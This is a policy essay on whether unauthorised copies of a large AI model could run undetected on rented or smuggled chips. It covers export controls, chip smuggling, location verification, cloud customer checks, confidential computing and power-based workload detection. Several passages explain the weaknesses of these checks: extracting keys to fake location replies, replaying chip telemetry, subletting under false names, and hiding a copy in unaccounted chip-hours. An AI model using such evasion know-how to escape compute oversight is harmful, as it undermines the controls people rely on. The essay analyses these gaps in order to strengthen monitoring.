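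Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, had about 50% of the world's calculating speed in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity for serving agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Li's study. The article also reports that one GB300 should serve as many agents as eight H200s. This measure of serving capacity is theoretical, and in a test with K3, GB300s achieved only about half the predicted speed. Still, an owner with mostly older chips may be able to run far fewer agents than its total in H100-equivalents suggests.

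Google and some other companies design accelerators with help from Broadcom, an American chip company. Broadcom has six customers for such chips and recently began shipping OpenAI's first accelerator, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*. In the quarter from May to July 2026, Anthropic overtook Google as Broadcom's largest customer.

Even fewer companies manufacture the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading accelerators except Huawei's. Huawei relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory. A government with influence over these companies can limit how many accelerators a country gets. But once a chip is sold, its maker usually has no say in which model the buyer runs.

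### What the owners control

The second premise of the argument from scarce hardware is that the sites are known and their owners control who uses them. Owners do control use in the sense that they can refuse a customer or cut one off. If investigators knew which account was running an unauthorised copy, they would need to persuade only one company to shut it down, and five companies own 71% of the world's capacity.

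The five owners' chips could run 440,000 to 710,000 copies of K3, and everyone else's could run 180,000 to 290,000. Even if the five monitored all their chips perfectly, someone looking for a place to run an unauthorised copy would still have many options.

An owner with fewer tenants knows more about them. Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user, so Amazon would have to ask only one tenant what was running there. An unauthorised copy of Claude on that campus would most likely be internal to Anthropic, which would be better placed than Amazon to find it.

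An ordinary cloud business has many more tenants. None of the five hyperscalers seems to publish how many customers rent accelerators, but we can roughly estimate the number of large tenants at Google. Half of its 5 million H100-equivalents would give the cloud business 2.5 million. If Google rented out 1% of those in lots of 20 to 32, each big enough for one copy of K3, it would have about 800 to 1,250 such tenants. Most of them would have ordinary reasons for renting that much.

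A cloud company would probably notice a large operation more easily than a small one. At Hyperstack's prices, a thousand copies of K3 would cost about $560 million a year, or 11% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. Any cloud company would want to know a good deal about a customer that important before signing a contract. One copy would cost $560,000 a year, or about 0.01% of CoreWeave's revenue, and would hardly stand out in the accounts. But an operator who wanted a thousand copies could divide them among dozens of cloud companies under different names.

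Subletting makes it harder to trace a tenant. If investigators suspect a server that a neocloud has rented to a larger cloud company, the neocloud can identify only its own customer. The larger company can give them the name on the account, which may be false or belong to another reseller. Unless one of these companies checks its customers carefully or examines what the chips are doing, only the last tenant knows which model is running.

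## How well the location of chips is known

Nobody has a complete list of where the world's AI chips are. The United States government learns about many chips when they are exported, but most AI computing capacity is inside the country, where one company can sell a server to another without reporting it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips that already existed.

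### From the factory to the second owner

When an Nvidia accelerator ends up in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, several companies have records of part of its route, but each mostly knows only who sold it the chip and who bought the chip from it.

| Step | Who has a record | What a government usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and packaging | TSMC, the packaging company and Nvidia | Licence applications, if the US has not approved the chip's designer |
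| Server maker and distributor | Each seller, for its own customers | Nothing, unless the sale needs an export licence |
| Export | The exporter and the shipping company | Customs papers, and a licence application or monthly report for some countries |
| Data centre | The operator | Usually nothing after delivery |
| Resale | The seller and the buyer | A licence application, if the sale needs one and the seller applies |

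Manufacturing is the easiest step to watch because fewer than 20 factories worldwide make the leading AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, requires these factories and the packaging companies to check who designed each chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks, and BIS tightened them in November 2026. A factory now needs a licence to ship an advanced data-centre chip to any country if BIS has not approved or authorised the chip's designer. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made in Taiwan, but it doesn't help anyone track an Nvidia chip after it leaves the factory.

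Server makers such as Dell know which chips they put in each machine, but they may sell the machine to a distributor, who may sell it to a reseller. American export rules require companies to keep their records for five years, so investigators who suspect a particular shipment can ask for the invoices. But the investigators have to know which company to ask, and then repeat the request for every later sale.

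After delivery, usually only the operator has an up-to-date inventory. But Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The power figures could be used to roughly check the inventory, since a site that had sold half its chips without disclosing it would use much less electricity.

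### US export controls in December 2026

The controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

Companies needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries even before the latest rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply a company headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. BIS normally refused licences to send the chips to China itself.

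BIS changed that in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now decides case by case on exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the chips in a GB200 rack exceed both limits, with a TPP of about 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB a second.

The exporter must certify that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau as it has shipped to American customers, and that these shipments won't delay any American orders. It must name any remote users of the chips who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, so chips made in Taiwan have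 to pass through the United States on their way to China and may incur a 25% import duty. The more favourable policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that BIS still presumes it will refuse requests to send the same chips to China from a third country.

A licensed sale leaves an unusually good record of who received the chips and how many. But there may be few more such sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, then stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

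China has also restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, the price would have been only $4,000 each, which is far too low. Unless the report is wrong, most of them must have been sold at another time or not yet counted as sales. At 16 chips per copy, 600,000 H200s could run 37,500 copies of Kimi K3. A Chinese government agency that had stolen an American model would not need smuggled chips to run it.

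The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with remote access. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which were regularly among the ten largest importers of American AI chips. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

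An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed countries. That is about 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each, enough for 23 to 37 copies of K3. Data centres that share work count as one. The rule also covers chips already installed if the operator later starts using them for such customers. To show that it did not know this, an exporter should keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

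The same rule requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies are exempt if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the chips' buyers, types, quantities and destinations. The reports don't have to include serial numbers, so BIS can use them to count the chips that enter Malaysia under the exemption, but not to identify one that later turns up elsewhere.

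BIS also claims that renting chips in third countries to Chinese companies has required a licence since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this claim contestable. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removes a control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models. The Biden administration adopted that control in January 2025, but nobody enforced it.

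All these rules are designed to keep computing power away from particular countries and companies. They produce little information about chips in the United States, or about chips in Europe or Japan owned by local companies. A criminal who rents 32 H100s in Texas under a false name does not encounter export controls.

### How many chips smugglers move

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how chips are usually smuggled. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. The exporter's records correctly show a sale to Malaysia, but they don't show which data centre has the chips. Some shipments contain a handful of chips, while others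 contain as many as 10,000 and go straight into a data centre.

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. They put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count shipments that are meant to look legal, so the evidence consists largely of press investigations and other indirect signs.

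A later Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months. If we assume that each chip cost $25,000 to $50,000, including its share of the server, this was roughly 20,000 to 40,000 chips, or 80,000 to 160,000 a year, which is close to the CNAS median. According to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At the same prices, those deals would involve at least 16,000 to 32,000 chips.

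If 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s, they would be less than 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, but they could still run about 4,400 copies of K3.

Prosecutions involve far fewer chips than the estimates. In November 2025, the US Justice Department charged a group with sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. According to the indictment, 400 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, reached China before investigators stopped two more shipments of 50 H200s and ten H100 servers in total. 400 A100s with 80 GB each have enough memory for 12 copies of K3, using 32 chips per copy.

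In March 2026, the department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At the prices assumed above, that would be tens of thousands of chips. One of the accused co-founded Supermicro, a large American server maker. If the charges are true, investigators can't always trust a server maker's records of where its machines went.

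Insiders may be the best source of information about such cases. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their reports. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report.

### Using delay to locate a chip

Location verification checks where a chip is from the time signals take to travel. With it, investigators would depend less on paperwork.

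A server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number using a secret key stored in its hardware, a calculation nobody can do without the key, and sends back the result. The landmark checks the result with a matching public key. The random number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old answer. The landmark also measures how long the reply took.

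Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go to the chip and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 km:

greatest distance in km = 100 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 500 km away, so it could be in Singapore, southern Malaysia or part of Indonesia. It can't be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is also within 200 km of that city, which rules out Singapore.

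The delay in a chip's reply can show that the chip is near but not that it is far away. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in China, or from one across the street from the landmark server on a slow connection. Cable detours and network equipment also add delay, so the landmark should repeat the test and use the fastest reply. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows.

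Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond through air or space, so a radio or satellite link can be faster than fibre. A cautious inspector would therefore allow 150 km per millisecond instead of 100. The chip that answered Singapore in 5 milliseconds could be up to 750 km away, which still rules out China.

The test depends on the chip's key staying secret, because it shows only that something holding the key is near the landmark. If smugglers use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to relay messages to a chip in China, they gain nothing, because the messages still have to travel to China and back. But if they can copy the key out of the chip, the computer in Malaysia can sign the replies itself while the chip works in China.

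Nvidia's H100s already have such a key, and researchers have used them to demonstrate location verification, but it is less clear how well the key is protected. Scher and Thiergart suspect that a capable state with the chip in its laboratory could extract the key, and they expect chips with better protection to take at least two years to develop. A faster option they describe is to seal an existing accelerator and a small secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. That might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Smugglers without a laboratory might fail to extract even the current keys, so location verification could work against them before it works against governments.

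Even when everything works, the test can only place a chip within a region, not a particular building. The area within 500 km of Singapore contains many data centres. The test is good at confirming that a chip is still in the country where its owner declared it, which is what export officials want to know. It can't detect an unauthorised copy of a model running on chips that have never moved.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

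Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory, and House members introduced a matching bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

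Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed agreed to keep the act in the final defence package. The act had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The package also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

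Sources differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable, relaying a press release from a House committee that supports the bill, writes that it requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version passed in March does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it accepts some existing business practices as security measures. Eastland's account of the December text helps explain the difference, since that text would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. The law would add little to existing records if the department accepted a yearly inventory signed by the owner, but would give BIS far better information than it has now if the department required signed replies from every chip. Either way, chips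 that stay in the United States would be exempt.

Around the start of December, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits. The requirement covers an important group of owners, but not neoclouds in the United States, or universities, banks and other businesses with their own servers. Tracking also works only while the customer keeps the software running. A server that stops reporting may have been stolen or just switched off, so someone has to investigate each case.

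Nvidia and other chip companies had earlier objected, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. The demonstration with H100s partly answers this objection, and Nvidia's decision to require tracking software makes it hard to maintain. The objection still has some force against the strongest version of tracking, because nobody has shown that the keys would withstand an attack by a state. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Prosecutions since then suggest otherwise, although charges alone do not prove that chips were diverted.

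Another worry is that a tracking feature could become a way into the chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips for China, and referred to American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers. Supporters of location verification can reply that the landmark only needs a signed number, not access to the chip's memory or the ability to turn the chip off, and that the House committee's bill didn't require a remote shut-off. This is a convincing defence of the method, but a Chinese buyer still can't easily confirm that an American chip contains the location feature and nothing else. Scher and Thiergart treat this as a difficulty for any treaty, since each side would want proof that the other had not tampered with the hardware.

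### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors enforcing an international agreement should track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. They give the example of 5,000 H100s, which draw about 6 megawatts, as much as around 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres in the world have more than 10 megawatts, so each could power a group of this size. A government could also use the reactor of a naval ship, which produces tens of megawatts or more. Chips become more efficient every year, which makes the same computing power easier to hide. At the efficiency measured at Colossus 2, matching the 5,000 H100s would now take a little over 4 megawatts.

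The figure of 5,000 chips was chosen with training in mind. A state could train a large model on 100,000 chips spread over 20 sites of this size without any one site standing out. A copy that only has to answer requests would stand out even less, since 5,000 H100s could run about 150 copies of K3 and a single copy would need about 40 kilowatts.

They add that searching for buildings would turn up too many irrelevant ones. More than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings run secret government networks that no country would let foreign inspectors visit. Inspectors who got in would still have to look for AI chips. New AI chips, by contrast, come from a few factories, which need machines that very few companies can make.

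Scher and Thiergart's simplest scheme needs no new technology. Each country declares where its AI chips are, and inspectors check a random sample in person against the register. Suppose a site has declared 5,000 chips but has secretly moved 32 of them elsewhere, enough for one copy of K3. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips chosen at random from the register, they have about a 48% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If they ask to see 500, the chance is about 97%. The site could cheat by bringing the chips back for the day, so Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and guards between visits. They expect the hardest part to be getting governments to admit inspectors, which the whole scheme requires.

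If inspectors lose track of a chip, they will have trouble finding it again, because from a distance it looks like any other computer part. Searching for buildings is therefore a useful backup to tracking chips, and Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both. They thought a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips. Epoch AI's map includes a few smaller sites, which suggests that outsiders can do somewhat better than that.

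### The chips already sold

If a tracking scheme began today, about 32 million H100-equivalents would already be in use. New chips would soon outnumber them. If the world's capacity tripled every year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, the existing chips would make up only a ninth of the total after two years. Tracking new chips would therefore help greatly to control the training of the largest models, which needs huge numbers of recent chips.

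It would do much less to prevent a single unauthorised copy, because that depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. If owners scrapped nine out of ten of today's chips, the rest could still run at least 100,000 copies of K3. Old chips process much less text than new ones, and future models may need more memory, so these copies would be slower and perhaps less capable than the best models of the time. But as companies replace their servers, many of the old ones will go on the second-hand market, where a private buyer attracts little attention.

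Some old chips could still join a scheme. H100s and later Nvidia chips have the keys they need to sign replies, so their owners could install the software. Workers could also fit tamper-proof enclosures to chips already in data centres. In both cases, someone first has to find the chip and get its owner to cooperate, and owners with something to hide are the least likely to come forward. Scher and Thiergart would rely on owners' declarations, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and they expect this to be less reliable than adding the protection at the factory.

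## How anyone could tell what the chips are running

To find an unauthorised copy on a chip that has never moved, someone has to learn what the chip is computing. Researchers can tell training from inference by measuring a single chip's power use, but nobody seems to have published a way to recognise one particular large model from outside the machine.

### What a cloud company knows about a tenant

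A cloud company needs some information to send bills and keep its machines running. Suppose a tenant rents 32 H100s at Hyperstack's price to run one copy of Kimi K3, with 60 agents that each write 20 tokens a second.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Account | A name, an email address and a means of payment |
| Bill | 32 chips, day and night, for about $46,000 a month |
| Power | Up to about 45 kilowatts |
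| Incoming traffic | About 1.6 terabytes when the tenant loads the weights, then mostly short requests |
| Outgoing traffic | About 40 kilobits of text a second, less than one traditional phone call |

None of this is suspicious, because a software company running the published version of K3 for its staff would leave the same records as a thief running a stolen model of similar size. The cloud company might notice a false name or a stolen credit card, but those are signs of fraud and don't show which model is running.

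A cloud company could learn much more by looking inside the server. Many cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which let several customers share a server. The company's control software runs underneath the customer's and can normally read the customer's memory. An engineer who looked there would find the program that runs the model, a file with the number of layers and experts, and the weights themselves. If the developer supplied its original weights, comparing the two sets would show whether the model was a copy. A customer who rents a whole server controls all the software on it, so the company would have to copy the disks or take the machine out of service to inspect it.

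Customers keep medical records and trade secrets on rented servers, so cloud companies' contracts usually let them inspect the contents only in a few situations, such as when a court orders it. A government can use a court order to override the contract, but the order doesn't help if the company has no technical means of reading the server's memory.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that hide a tenant's data from the owner of the machine. On a rented server with Nvidia accelerators, it works roughly like this:

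1. The tenant starts a virtual machine in a protected mode. The main processor encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the processor, so the owner's control software can read only scrambled data.
2. The accelerator also enters a protected mode, in which it blocks attempts from outside to read its memory.
3. The processor and the accelerator each produce a report on the basic software they have started, and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The tenant checks the signatures and compares the reports with the expected values. Engineers call this step attestation.
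4. If the reports are correct, the tenant sends the key that unlocks the encrypted weights.
5. The processor unlocks the weights inside its protected memory and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted connection.

The owner still knows how many chips the tenant uses, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out, and it can switch the server off. But it can't read the weights or the texts, even if a court orders it to. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a state with ample resources. An ordinary cloud company would be much less likely to break this protection.

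Attestation can also show an inspector which model a server has loaded, without revealing the weights, if the signed report covers the weights as well as the software. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a country testing another's model could use this to confirm that the other country really uses that model. The method works only if the tenant agrees to include the weights in the report, which a thief would have no reason to do.

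### Rules on knowing the customer

A cloud company that doesn't know what a tenant is running can at least find out who the tenant is. Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to identify their customers, a practice called "know your customer".

The US government proposed a similar duty for cloud companies in January 2024, in BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). A 2021 presidential order had told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders, according to the official text on Justia (2024). Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, which would have helped with subletting. Its AI provisions came from a second order, which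 President Trump revoked in January 2025. The AGORA database of AI laws still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which was based on a March 2025 copy, and BIS does not appear to have completed it since.

The proposal would have left large gaps anyway. It applied only to foreign customers, and the AI reports it required were about training large models. An American criminal could have rented 32 H100s for inference without triggering either duty.

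The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes stricter demands on foreign data centres. Its official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence on their customers". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign. An exporter that was aware a forbidden use was highly probable also counts as knowing about it, even if it asked no questions.

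These checks establish who the customer is and who owns it. What the chips compute matters mainly for one exception, which covers systems that only recommend products or posts. The exporter claims it by reporting the arrangement to BIS. A Norwegian company with no ties to the embargoed countries would still pass the customer checks if it ran a stolen American model in Malaysia.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access, and presented a bill to grant that authority.

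The House of Representatives took up its version of that bill on 12 January 2026, as the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows, and passed it that month. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the Senate version but considers its definition of cloud services too narrow. The bill was still pending at the start of December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

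Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That might encourage companies to share their suspicions, but it would not give them a way to recognise a stolen model.

A particular licence or contract imposes duties on some data centres. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the US government imposes customer checks case by case, and that it has announced "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for licences in certain Middle Eastern countries. Nvidia has reportedly told customers that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms (Mint, *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*).

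As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to require cloud companies in the United States to verify the identity of everyone who rents AI chips there, or to find out which models they run. Sanctions law forbids dealings with certain people and organisations, so many companies check customers' names against the official lists. But this check doesn't stop a customer who uses someone else's name.

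Rules on identifying cloud customers vary elsewhere. China's Cybersecurity Law requires real identities for internet access and several other online services, and the large Chinese cloud companies ask customters to verify who they are. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates companies that develop, sell or use AI systems. Its NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but has no general requirement to identify everyone who rents accelerators. Individual countries may have their own rules.

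Even when a government suspects a specific cloud company, it can take years to establish the facts. In 2024 the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting chips to China. The department requested Nvidia's records in May 2025 and inspected sites with Singapore's police, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The case was still open in November 2026. Tracing where a company's chips went is easier than finding out which models they ran, because chip shipments leave invoices and shipping papers.

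### How training differs from inference

Workload classification means inferring what a chip is computing from outside measurements, without relying on paperwork. It works best for large training runs, because thousands of chips go through the same steps together.

In each training step, the chips run the model on a batch of text, work backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and then adjust the parameters. Inference only runs the model forwards. During training, servers also exchange corrections, which produces regular bursts of traffic that inference lacks.

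At a large site, these steps can show up in the electricity supply. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load when averaged over an hour. Within seconds, though, the load can drop from nearly full power to 20 or 25% when many chips fall idle at once, and recover just as fast. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a drop would be about 17 megawatts. Inference load also varies, but at random, because it depends on when users send requests.

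*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies this idea to the electricity meter of a whole data centre. The paper models the site's power as one dominant training run plus a background of smaller ones, each with its own rhythm. In the comparison case, where there is nothing to detect, inference replaces the dominant run. A method like this might reveal a secret training run without the owner's help, if the electricity company shared its readings. It is not designed to reveal a running copy of a stolen model, which would add only 10 to 45 kilowatts of ordinary inference to a site that may draw hundreds of megawatts.

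Measurements of individual chips are more precise. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a magnetic sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 recordings of five seconds each. They covered 17 freely available language models, in training and inference, and 25 other conditions, including an idle chip. Their program first decided whether the chip was doing AI work, then whether the work was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not encountered before. (Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time, because more than half of the recordings were of training.)

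The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip adjusted the parameters, because it spends that part of the step waiting for memory. The sensor took ten million readings a second, but the program did almost as well with one in 256, or about 39,000 a second. That is slightly fewer than in an ordinary music recording, so fairly cheap sensors might be enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, on models of up to 21 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as K3 has. Nobody knows yet how well the method works when many chips share one model. An operator can make training harder to recognise by slowing it down and changing how it runs, though a program trained on such attempts still caught most of them. The operator of an unauthorised copy wouldn't need to disguise its inference, because most rented servers with a large model are expected to run inference.

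A cheaper option is to use the power, temperature and speed readings that Nvidia's chips already report through their software. Rahman and Tajdari used these to recognise training without slowing the chip (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). But whoever controls the software can replay old readings or invent new ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. On a rented server, the tenant may control the software. The tenant has no access to the cable, so a sensor there avoids this problem if the owner is willing to install it.

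*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their computations grow more alike. In much of today's training, a model writes many answers and a program scores them, so the chips spend a lot of their time on inference.

### Why one model's inference looks like another's

All large language models repeat much the same cycle of reading and multiplying during inference. The rhythm of this cycle depends on the number and size of the layers, so two models of different design should leave somewhat different traces. But it also depends on the type of chip, the software, the length of the texts and the number of texts in a batch.

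Batch size, the number of texts a model processes at once, can affect the trace more than the choice of model does. For a single text, K3 reads about three to five times as many bytes per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When K3 works on 64 texts instead of one, it reads about eight times as many bytes in each pass. An observer who didn't know the batch size could therefore easily mistake a change in the number of users for a change of model. Storing the weights in fewer bits would also alter the trace.

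Two versions of the same model are even harder to tell apart. If a thief gives a stolen model some extra training, its weights change, but it still performs the same calculations in the same order. At a licensed host, a permitted copy and an excess copy perform the same calculations with the same weights, so no power measurement could show which one the contract allows.

Some results suggest that the task isn't hopeless. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system, WAVE, that distinguishes families of inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy. It relies on detailed counters inside the chip, and collecting their readings makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long, so an owner could use it for short checks at most. Recognising a family of workloads is also much less than recognising one company's weights. Rahman and Tajdari mention another study, from 2022, in which researchers worked out the structure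 of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable.

A developer could improve the odds by running its own model on the cloud company's hardware and recording its power draw. Scher and Thiergart make a similar suggestion for training runs, where temporary access to an operator's code would supply correctly labelled examples for a classifier. The developer's recordings would have to cover the batch sizes, text lengths and compressed versions that a thief might use. This seems worth trying with a model like K3, whose weights anyone can download, but no published test appears to have tried it on a model that large.

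More detailed measurements also threaten privacy. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts depends on the text, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from those choices. A sensor precise enough to recognise a model might therefore reveal some of what the model's users write.

### Declaring workloads and re-running a sample

Scher and Thiergart describe another approach, in which the operator declares everything its chips do and an inspector checks the declarations. For inference, the operator could record which model handled each request, the input, the output and the random numbers the software used to choose words. The inspector would then rerun a random sample of entries on trusted hardware with the same model. If the outputs differed by more than small rounding errors, the inspector would know the declaration was false.

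The inspector also adds up the chip-hours, but accounting strict enough to rule out a large training run can still miss a running copy. A site with 5,000 H100s has 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 99% of them, 36,000 remain unexplained. A training run that needed 16,000 H100s for a month would take 11.5 million chip-hours, so hiding it in these gaps would require about 320 such sites. One copy of K3 running on 32 H100s needs only 23,000 chip-hours a month, which would fit into the gap at a single site.

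The operator might close the gap by claiming that the 32 chips had served a permitted model. About 0.6% of the chip-hours in the register would then be false. If the inspector re-ran 500 entries, each representing one chip-hour chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry would be about 96%. Inventing entries that pass the test is difficult because the operator has to produce the correct outputs, which takes the computing time it is trying to hide.

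Chips that the operator declares idle are a problem, since large AI sites leave 20 to 40% of their power capacity unused on average. Power readings can help, because a chip that draws full power is not idle. Detecting this is much easier than identifying which model a chip is running.

Re-running requires the weights and samples of users' texts, which no developer wants to hand to a foreign government. Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, though they call building one "a tall order". They also suggest that a secure processor sealed in with each accelerator could take snapshots of the accelerator's memory and compare them with the declared work, without showing the contents to anyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the wider project to develop such processors as still at an early design stage in 2026. The processor could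 find an exact match for stolen weights in a snapshot if they were unchanged, but it would have to look for a close match if the thief had rounded them to fewer bits.

### Links too narrow for training

The last method restricts what a group of chips can do, so that inspectors have less to classify. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with a very slow outside connection. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the equipment but would not need to see any code, and existing technology would need only minor changes.

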